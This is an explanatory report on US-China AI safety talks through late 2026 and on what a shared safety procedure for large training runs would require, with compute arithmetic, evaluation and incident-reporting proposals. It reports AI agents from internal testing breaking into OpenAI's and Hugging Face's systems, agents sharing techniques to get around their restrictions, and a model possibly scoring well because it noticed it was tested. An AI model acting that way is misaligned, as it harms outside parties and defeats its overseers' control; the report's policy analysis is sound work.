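# Shared Safety Procedures for Large AI Training Runs between the United States and China

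## Background: large training runs and the official talks

American and Chinese companies train nearly all of the world's most capable AI models. One proposal for reducing the danger from these models is for developers in both countries to follow common safety procedures during training, and for the two sides to exchange some of the knowledge this requires. As of early December 2026, the two governments have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to open a channel for warning each other of incidents, but they have announced no common procedure for training.

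### What a training run is

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A training run is the computation that sets these numbers, which start out close to random. The training program has the model predict the next fragment of a text, compares the prediction with the real text, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this across trillions of words. A later stage of the training run is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as writing software and the program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

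A model develops its abilities during training rather than having them programmed in. Developers find out what it can do by testing it, either at the end or on copies of the weights saved partway through, and they sometimes miss things. This uncertainty is the basic reason for wanting safety procedures around training. The finished weights also fit on a few ordinary storage drives, and whoever holds them can run the model on far less hardware than the training took.

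The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into it. Four quantities multiply together:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

The share is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and some of them fail. Take 50,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second (a thousand trillion), and suppose the developer gets 40% of that capacity for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

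50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations

A developer with half as many chips would reach the same total in 180 days. The cluster in the example does 2 × 10^19 useful operations a second and passes 10^26 on day 58. Another 30 days of reinforcement learning on the same chips would add about 5 × 10^25, so any rule tied to an amount of compute has to specify which training stages count. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, since better training methods produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

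A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, carry out the largest training runs in the United States. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. US export controls limit the chips they can buy, but by some measures their models are close behind American ones. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, cites figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index for a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two models' answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 had 1,464, a gap at which the higher-ranked model wins about 55% of direct comparisons. Votes on chat answers are poor evidence about dangerous abilities, and newer models have since come out. Still, such a small gap makes it hard to argue that only one country's training runs matter.

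### How one country's model could harm both

A developer in either country could finish the example run without knowing that the resulting model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen or break into computer networks unaided. A thief could then copy the weights, the developer could publish them, or a criminal could pay for access. The victims could live in any country, including the developer's own.

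Chinese scholars close to the policy debate count this worry among their main concerns. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, points to the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities beyond states. Xiao also warns that a government could mistake a rival's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The newsletter aisafetychina summarised Xiao's views in May 2026 in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. It also summarised an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank, whose analysts warn that loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological, financial and other crises.

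Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary and chief American negotiator on AI, names much the same dangers. In a September interview reported in Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he listed runaway AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) and non-state groups. He also held OpenAI's management responsible for the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The overlap between the two sides' lists would be an agreement's main advantage.

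A false warning reportedly almost caused a clash in the spring. Huxiu, citing a CNN report of 18 September based on four sources, writes that an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to process information on a Chinese cargo ship. The resulting report wrongly said the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops were assembling to board when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they were unaware of the matter. If the account is right, the error came from how people used an ordinary chatbot. Stricter rules for training frontier models might have done little to prevent it, while a quick way for the two governments to talk would have mattered more.

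### Three things people call sharing safety

Proposals to "share safety" with a rival can mean quite different commitments:

- In a **safety exchange**, one side passes on methods, test results or incident reports, and the other may use or ignore them. An American developer might explain to a Chinese one how it tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon.
- A **shared safety standard** obliges developers in both countries to reach an agreed level of safety or quality of testing, by whatever steps they choose. Both might have to show that no model they release gives an amateur real help with a pathogen.
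- A **common safety procedure** fixes the steps themselves. Both might have to halt the example run on day 58, when it passes 10^26 operations, carry out an agreed set of tests, and resume only if the results are good enough.

An exchange of best practices can begin with a single meeting, and neither side is bound to act on what it hears. A standard requires the two sides to agree on what counts as "real help" and how to measure it. A procedure intrudes more on companies, because each government needs some way of knowing what happens in the other country's data centres during a run. An official who offers to exchange best practices is therefore not offering to accept the obligations of a standard or a procedure.

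### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covered one military use of AI and placed no duty on anyone who trains a model. aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with that result and reports that the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

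Talks resumed with Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters on 19 May that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed on a dialogue between the two governments. Guo gave no agenda. Bessent ranked planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements and said their aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state groups.

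Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had described a broader purpose than this. He wanted the two countries to "check brakes before setting off" and to compete in raising safety, which aisafetychina took as an opening for a wider range of subjects. Taken literally, the brake comparison fits checks before training or release better than keeping models away from terrorists. But Xie used the phrase in an interview and made no proposal with it.

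The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the fact sheet on the visit, recorded an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The AI talks later fit within this general frame. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a specialist forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, found progress on science and technology uneven and the promise of the new channels for dialogue uncertain. Bessent expected the AI talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about four months.

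### New York and Washington, September 2026

On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. They mostly discussed trade. Despite its headline, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, devotes only one sentence to AI. Four days later the Chinese commerce ministry described the AI portion as the two countries' "first dialogue" on the subject under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only within those consultations, because the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva. The ministry's wording does show that the AI talks are now handled by the officials who also negotiate tariffs and farm purchases.

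Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed in New York on a formal dialogue, including an emergency line for AI safety incidents. According to Now Finance, he hoped to start discussing protocols that would bring the two governments to a common view of the main risks, and expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. According to Huxiu, the difficulty was that somebody has to decide which incidents qualify, and China did not want the United States to decide alone. Chip export controls stayed off the agenda, and American accusations that Chinese companies had copied US models by distillation did not stop the talks.

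Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. On 24 September, the day of the summit, Trump posted that "Super Intelligence" would be a big topic "but I want to leave it exactly where it is" (quoted in The News International, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi*, 2026). The summit's results on AI were correspondingly modest, and the two governments described them slightly differently.

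The American record is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the passages that appear in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries "established" a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue (SI Dialogue) to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", and the next exchange "will occur by November 2026". They also agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The White House added that the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change Trump wanted because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

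Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also describes a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. But Xinhua used "AI" throughout and has continued to do so, which seems inconsistent with an agreement on the new name. Xinhua reported that the two countries had agreed to establish the dialogue, while the White House treated it as already existing. It also gave the date of the next round as "in November" rather than "by November", a small difference that leaves some room for argument about whether a round was late.

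Neither version requires anyone to test a model, report a training run or stop one. The incident channel comes closest to a practical commitment, but its terms were missing. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. For example, the announcement did not specify whether a developer's government should call if a model in training broke out of its test environment but harmed nobody. CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), judged that the summit had brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts it consulted valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

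Washington also set a limit on where the dialogue could lead. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, endorsed talks with China but wrote that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. His objection doesn't strictly exclude a bilateral rule for training runs, which would not need a global institution, but it does suggest that Washington has little interest in binding rules.

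Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described a more ambitious agenda for November in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which drew on conversations with people involved in the talks. A person close to the Chinese negotiators said that time had been short in September, so the specifics would wait for the next round. Yuyuan Tantian expected the two sides to work on a common grading of risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. It also wanted the incident channel to specify which events a government must report, how soon, with what information, and what follows if it fails to report them. Those terms would turn a voluntary exchange into a duty to report, but they appeared in state-linked media and not in any joint document.

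### The November speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides expected to share their "best practices" for testing advanced models ahead of release and for making sure that humans stay in command of the technology. He also said that the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that its purpose was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings.

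The safety exchange Bessent described is the closest the official talks have come to safe training, but it falls short of a common procedure because neither country would have to adopt the other's practices. It also concerns testing before release. A common procedure would have to begin earlier, because by the time that testing happens, the training run may be over and the finished weights may have been on company servers for weeks, where someone could steal them or staff may already be using the model.

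Ambassador Xie Feng spoke at the same dinner. According to Phoenix Television's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he called for wider cooperation in trade, science and technology and for careful handling of differences. The report attributes the specific plans for an incident channel and an exchange of testing norms only to Bessent.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged closer communication and coordination against AI's safety risks, and wanted to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This wording could cover training, release and military use, but it was an appeal by Xi and came with no agreed measure.

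The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving the technology, and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers the interview through a Reuters report. If his account is accurate, the agreement extends the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to military force in general. It should be treated with caution, because Xinhua's report of the meeting doesn't mention military decisions and Bessent's wording shifted from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", a narrower category that could leave out many uses of AI in war. In any case, the understanding would govern how armed forces use a model, so a developer could comply with it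 while training that model without any safety checks.

It is less clear whether the round of the SI Dialogue due by November took place. Yonhap, the South Korean news agency that wrote The Korea Times' report, had guessed in September that the promised exchange would be the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen itself, and Bessent's speech fits that reading. Neither Xinhua's account of 19 November nor the Reuters report on Bessent's interview mentions a separate session of officials. The caption to *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri that Caixin published on 24 November, still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met without publicity, or both governments may count the presidents' conversation as the round. No agreed testing practices, definition of an incident or rules for the channel have become public. Abiri treats developers' obligations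 before they release a system as the next topic for the two governments.

The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that the planned tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce were left for that meeting, and mentions no AI item. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that it was easier to show results on farm trade than on AI and chip controls, and that both sides might prefer to start there.

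## What a common safety procedure would require of a training run

A common safety procedure would begin weeks before training, whereas the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September would be used after something had gone wrong. This section returns to the example of a run on 50,000 chips for 90 days, about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and adds 30 days of reinforcement learning at the end.

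A full procedure would have about eight steps, and official statements cover only a few of them. Most of the other ideas come from researchers and companies, who usually have one country's developers in mind. Nobody has agreed on notice periods or pass marks, so the ones here are illustrations.

| Step | Identical in both countries | Left to each government | What the other side would see | Official mention by early December 2026 |
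|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and notice | The trigger, the way of counting compute, the notice period | Which agency receives the notice; penalties | That a large run is coming, and its rough size | None |
| Written risk assessment | The dangers it must cover | Format and reviewers | A short summary | None |
| Protection of weights, isolation of systems | A minimum level of security | Technical means, staff vetting | Confirmation of the level, without details | Only Bessent's aim of keeping models from non-state groups |
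| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test points, scoring, pass marks | Who runs the tests | Pass or fail for each danger | Partly: Bessent's exchange on testing before release |
| Stop and restart | Findings that force a halt; conditions for resuming | Which official can order a halt | That a run has stopped, and over which danger | None |
| Safety cases | What a developer must show before internal use and before release | Who approves them | The conclusion and main evidence | None, though Bessent's exchange covers part of the evidence |
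| Incident notices | Classes, deadlines, contents | How companies report at home | The notice and later corrections | Yes: both governments, but without terms |
| Records | What to log and for how long | Where to store it | Agreed totals | None |

### The trigger and the notice

The trigger is the amount of compute or level of capability at which the procedure starts to apply. Compute has a large advantage because the developer knows it in advance. A developer that reserves 50,000 chips for 90 days can calculate the total compute while planning the run and notify its government 30 days before the start. The notice would give the planned compute, the dates and the developer's name. The government would then tell the other country that a run of this size was coming, but could withhold the model's design and training data.

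The two countries would have to count operations in the same way. Including reinforcement learning brings the example to 2.1 × 10^26 operations. Number format also affects the count, because chips do more operations per second with shorter, less precise numbers. Moving from 16 bits to 8 usually doubles the speed, and on Nvidia's Rubin chips it multiplies it by 4.4, according to Vladimir Nesov's comment on the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Two developers with equal clusters and schedules could therefore truthfully report very different totals.

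### What a trigger of 10^26 would miss

California and New York already use 10^26 operations as a threshold in their AI laws, so it is an obvious candidate for the trigger. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, and some of them advanced the frontier, as Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed on 4 December (Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, added that many of the models used far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN. Under a 10^26 trigger, Anthropic could therefore have trained most of its 2026 models without sending a notice or running any agreed tests.

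Anthropic has not said which models used more. Nesov guesses that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, did, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. If that's right, the trigger would still cover the most capable models and miss the ones just behind them. That failure is smaller than the headline figure suggests, but it would grow quickly. Nesov also guesses that training methods which became available in 2026 need only about a third as much compute for the same result. With such methods, a developer could match the example run using 5.2 × 10^25 operations, which the same cluster would complete in 30 days without reaching the trigger.

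Kaplan thinks that as research gets more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificially generated training data and reinforcement learning all use it. One possible fix is to apply the trigger to the developer instead of the run. The example cluster does about 6 × 10^26 useful operations in a year, so its owner would be covered however it divided them among runs.

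Kaplan's figures describe one American company. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips, so an even larger share of their runs probably falls below 10^26. A trigger set at the same level in both countries could then apply mostly to American developers, and the US government would have good reason to object.

A lower threshold would help. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that American law should use 10^25 for large developers. The example cluster passes 10^25 on day 6, and a developer with only 5,000 such chips reaches it on day 58. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that this threshold would burden smaller developers and favour rich ones. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks put the leading models near 10^27, a hundred times higher. Kaplan's disclosure four days later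 suggests that gap is much too large for most Claude models, but the worry about cost is reasonable. The cost of a low threshold depends on what developers must do when they cross it. A two-page notice is cheap, while months of biological testing could ruin a small company. It's also unclear whether 10^25 would be low enough, since "far less than 10^26" has no stated lower limit.

### Later training and borrowed weights

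Suppose the developer stops the main run after 52 days, at 9 × 10^25 operations, and then does the reinforcement learning as a separate project, using another 5 × 10^25. Neither part reaches 10^26, but the finished model has taken 1.4 × 10^26. The obvious rule is to count all the operations used to produce the weights, regardless of when they happened or what the developer called them.

Counting inherited compute is harder when the weights come from another developer. Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models for anyone to download. Moonshot AI released one such open-weight model, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026. A developer in either country could download it and spend 3 × 10^25 operations training it to write attack software. For a full count, that developer would need a figure from Moonshot for the compute already used to train Kimi K3.

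Both countries could require anyone who publishes weights to state how much compute was used to train them. They could also set a much lower trigger for further training on a model whose original training exceeded the main trigger. If the lower trigger were 10^24 operations, the example cluster would reach it in 14 hours. Compute totals would still be incomplete for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, because the new model's total excludes the operations used to produce the original. Someone would therefore have to measure what the new model can do.

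### Measuring capability instead

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the text-prediction stage of a training run, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts, so a lower loss means a better model. Pachocki suggested that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss is practical because a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

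Kaplan replied that loss misses most of what reinforcement learning adds. The comparison below uses OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The relation between loss and capability also changes over time. 机器之心 reported that the evaluation group METR found OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, but the capability index had not sped up similarly.

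Loss figures from two companies can't be compared directly, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. For an agreement between the two countries, American and Chinese developers would need a common body of test text that neither had trained on. Even then, a developer could make its loss look worse without losing customers, for example by changing the last stage of pretraining. It would have more to lose by making the finished model look weak, because it would have to sell a worse product or lie about a better one.

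Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: a capability index, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The index seems the best of these for a trigger, but it is measured after training, so it can't determine whether a developer should send a notice beforehand. Instead, the procedure could cover a run of any size if the developer's previous model scored above an agreed level on the index. For a developer with no previous model, compute alone would determine whether the procedure applied. An agreement would probably need both triggers, because neither works well by itself.

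### Before the run starts

With the notice, the developer would give its government a written risk assessment. The assessment would list the abilities the developer expects the finished model to have, the dangers it expects, and the test results that would make it stop training. It would be due before training starts, because a developer that has already spent 90 days on a model has strong reasons to decide that a worrying result is acceptable. The two countries would have to agree on the list of dangers. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are natural candidates, because officials or scholars on both sides have already named them. The other government would see only a summary, since the full document might describe the developer's plans or the weaknesses in its defences.

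The developer would also have to secure the system before training began, because a thief could steal partly trained weights and finish the training. A common minimum might require that no one person can copy the weights alone and that the training system has no open connection to the internet. Each government could choose its own technical means of meeting this standard. Neither would want to show those means to the other, so the other side would have to rely on a confirmation that the developer meets the standard, though inspectors might one day check this.

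Isolation has to extend beyond the main training run. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from OpenAI's internal testing, where a model has tools and tasks and can cause harm more easily than during pretraining. A rule that isolated only the training computers would not have covered them.

### Tests during the run

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes one kind for biological weapons, in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without. The evaluators measure how much the model raises the success rate.

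Evaluators might test the example run on day 58, when it passes 10^26 operations; on day 90, when pretraining ends; on day 105, halfway through reinforcement learning; and on day 120, when reinforcement learning ends. They can work on a saved copy of the weights, so training could continue during the tests. A week of continued training adds 1.2 × 10^25 operations, about 8% of the main run, so the two governments would have to decide whether to allow it. A strict rule would halt the run until the results came in.

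The late tests matter because a clean result on day 90 is little evidence of how the model will behave on day 120. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o at the same pretraining loss. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers toward smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward among thousands of practice tasks can teach a model to misbehave. As evidence, Kaplan cites an automated audit of four recent Claude models for misbehaviour, in which lower scores are better. Scores improved from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which could explain part of its good result. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

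Agreeing on pass marks would be harder than agreeing on dates. Suppose 10 of 100 novices complete the simulated attack without the model, and 25 of 100 do so with it. The measured difference is 15 percentage points, but with groups of this size the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 25 points. If the limit is 10 points, one government could say that the model had failed, and the other that nobody had shown it to be over the limit. The procedure would have to specify which end of the interval to compare with the limit. It would also have to specify who counts as a novice, how long novices get, and how hard evaluators must try to bring out the model's abilities, since a dangerous model can look safe if they make little effort.

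The other side would see whether the model had passed the tests for each danger. It should not see the biological test tasks, because they could serve as instructions for causing harm.

Official statements cover only part of this step. Besides Bessent's planned exchange, a Chinese state broadcaster's post raised "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Neither mentions testing during training.

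### Who stops the run

If the day 58 test shows that the model gives novices real help with a pathogen, the developer's staff will see the result first, so they should have to stop the run without waiting for an official. But they work for the company that loses most by stopping, so their government needs the power to order a halt if they hesitate. Either government is very unlikely to give the other that power. When a run in one country stopped over a biological finding, the other country's government would be told the reason, and later that the run had resumed.

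A common procedure should set the conditions for restarting a run as carefully as it defines the finding that halts one. At a minimum, the developer should explain the finding in writing, say what it has changed, and pass the same type of test again, and someone outside the project should judge whether it has done so. After the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models and largely resumed once they had strengthened their internal safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. That may have been the right decision in both cases, but a common procedure would need to define "strengthened" in a way that a second party could test.

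Some findings may have no quick remedy. If a model has learned a great deal of biology, the developer might have to retrain it on different data, or might keep the model but show that its security and its controls on users are good enough. The two countries would have to allow the same options, or a developer in the more lenient country could continue with a model that its rival had to give up.

Bessent has rejected a general pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause". The halt described here would stop only the run that produced a bad result, and the same result would stop a Chinese run. This answers his objection only if Washington can find out whether the Chinese run stopped.

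### Before internal use and before release

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. The example run would need two, because internal use and public access carry different dangers. When staff start using the new model as an agent inside the company, the main questions are whether it could damage or escape the company's systems and whether anyone would notice. When the public gets access, the developer also has to deal with people who want help with crimes. The argument has to be stricter still for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot take the model back.

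Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the US-China talks should next take up what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel only works after a problem has occurred. Abiri adds that an idea that has already become policy in the United States stands in the way. Kratsios's opposition to global governance is one clear obstacle.

Abiri's proposal has two advantages. Release is public, so the other side can at least see when it happens, and testing before release is already on Bessent's list. But release comes late, as does the testing in Bessent's exchange. Anthropic's most capable released model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 on the company's capability index. A model that was available only inside Anthropic in November scores 186.3, according to 机器之心, and Kaplan confirmed that it is the strongest model staff are using. A rule for releases would not cover that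 model until Anthropic decided to release it.

This is why the procedure also needs the earlier safety case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a delay that would fit this procedure. A company would wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, which would give evaluators time to work before the model starts helping to build its successor. If the two countries adopted the delay, both would have to use the same number of days, because a company that waits even briefly loses ground to a rival that doesn't.

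### Incident notices and the Hugging Face breach

An incident channel needs agreed classes of incident, each with a deadline. Three would cover most cases:

- A model gets out of its test environment but stays inside the company. The developer tells its own government within a week, and the other government receives a summary later.
- A model gets into an outsider's systems, or someone steals the weights. The developer has 24 hours to tell its government, which has another 48 to tell the other side.
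- An attack or malfunction is still going on and could cross borders. The governments speak at once, even if they know very little.

The breach of July 2026 is a useful test for a common safety procedure. OpenAI's agents, working on internal test tasks they could not complete, broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and then into Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to a timeline published on 29 July (Fortune, 2026). In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI system had accessed some internal datasets and credentials. At that point, the company was still working out whether customers were affected, and it had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible.

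A second Fortune (2026) article, from August, reported that OpenAI seemed not to know its agents had attacked another company until Hugging Face disclosed the breach. On 16 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI had been affected. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found the intrusion into its own systems on 19 July and realised the next day that it and the Hugging Face breach were the same incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed the connection on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

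Under the deadlines above, nobody would have reported the attack while it was happening, because the developer did not know about it. OpenAI would have had to tell the US government about the internal intrusion by 26 July and, once it made the connection, about the outside breach by 21 July. Beijing would have heard by 23 July, two days after the news was public. The channel would have given China almost no extra warning of this incident, but it would be more useful for one that the companies kept quiet.

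The victim had the best chance to give an earlier warning. If companies attacked by AI agents also had to report the attacks, Washington could have told Beijing by 19 July at the latest that an AI agent of unknown origin had broken into a large platform. The notice would have contained little detail, but Chinese platforms could have looked for similar intrusions. It would also have shown that Washington was not treating the attack as Chinese while its origin was still unknown.

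The first notice will often be incomplete. Hugging Face published a technical reconstruction on 27 July and corrected part of it on 30 July, as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts. Requiring a full explanation by a deadline would lead to either silence or mistakes, so the procedure should require a short early notice, followed by updates.

The definition of an incident could have excluded the breach. In September the United States proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, and an official could reasonably have decided that a few datasets and credentials did not qualify. The Center for American Progress also recommends starting with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat", although it wants American officials to brief China on this breach. A definition based on what the model did would work better here than one based on the damage,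 because it was clear that an AI agent had got into another company's systems without permission well before anyone knew how serious the breach was.

A low bar for reporting might also produce earlier warnings. Khalid (2026) reports in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* that OpenAI's agents used an abandoned German website in the spring to exchange techniques for getting around their restrictions, posting about 18,000 times. The exchange did little harm by itself. If OpenAI had noticed and reported it at the time, officials would have had months of warning that such agents could cooperate outside their test environment. Khalid wants both governments to write the rules on what companies must detect, log and report.

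Domestic law first has to require companies to report incidents, because a government can't pass on a report that no company had to make. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with rules on incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but California's did not cover the OpenAI breach (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Before the September talks, Washington floated the idea that American and Chinese developers "police themselves" and share information about AI-directed cyberattacks (The Jerusalem Post, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*). In July, self-policing would have depended on a company that had not yet noticed what its agents were doing.

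### Records

The developer would keep records throughout the run so that someone could later establish what happened. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every computing job in a database, with the chip-hours it used and details such as the type of work, the model and the data. The database is meant to show how much of a company's compute goes into making models more capable, but it would also work for these records. For the example run, it would show 108 million chip-hours of pretraining and 36 million of reinforcement learning. The developer would add test results, decisions to stop or resume, and a list of everyone who had copied the weights.

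Chip-hours alone aren't enough to determine whether a run passed the trigger, because the number of operations also depends on how much of the chips' capacity the developer used. The example developer used 40%. If it claimed 25%, the same 108 million chip-hours would come to 9.7 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 trigger, and the main run would seem to need no notice. The two countries would therefore have to require the raw measurements behind the percentage as well as the total.

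A common procedure would also need evaluators to read the records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several independent organisations about as much access as the company's own risk assessment teams have, so that the evaluators can verify safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Under a common procedure, each government could choose its own evaluators, keep the full records at home, and share only agreed totals and the dates of tests and halts with the other.

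## How common procedures differ from company safety frameworks

Until the two governments agree on a procedure, each developer mostly decides for itself how to keep a training run safe. The leading American companies publish those decisions in company safety frameworks, which cover the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. These frameworks already contain some steps of a common procedure, including capability tests and safety cases. But a company can rewrite its own framework, and it has the most reason to do so when a rival is close behind.

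### Frameworks in the United States

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It has four capability thresholds:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons:** the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them.
- **New chemical and biological weapons:** the model can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
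- **Sabotage:** the company relies heavily on AI systems that have enough access and independence to make a later catastrophe more likely.
- **Automated research:** AI does the work of large teams of top researchers, or greatly speeds it up.

For each threshold, Anthropic describes what it will do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The two nearly match for known weapons, where Anthropic promises to filter dangerous answers, continually try to break those filters, and protect the model weights. They differ more for automated research, where Anthropic thinks developers should make a strong case that even a top-tier state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to do security research, keep full logs of its AI development, run alignment tests and publish reports, and it says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about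 the safety of such advanced AI.

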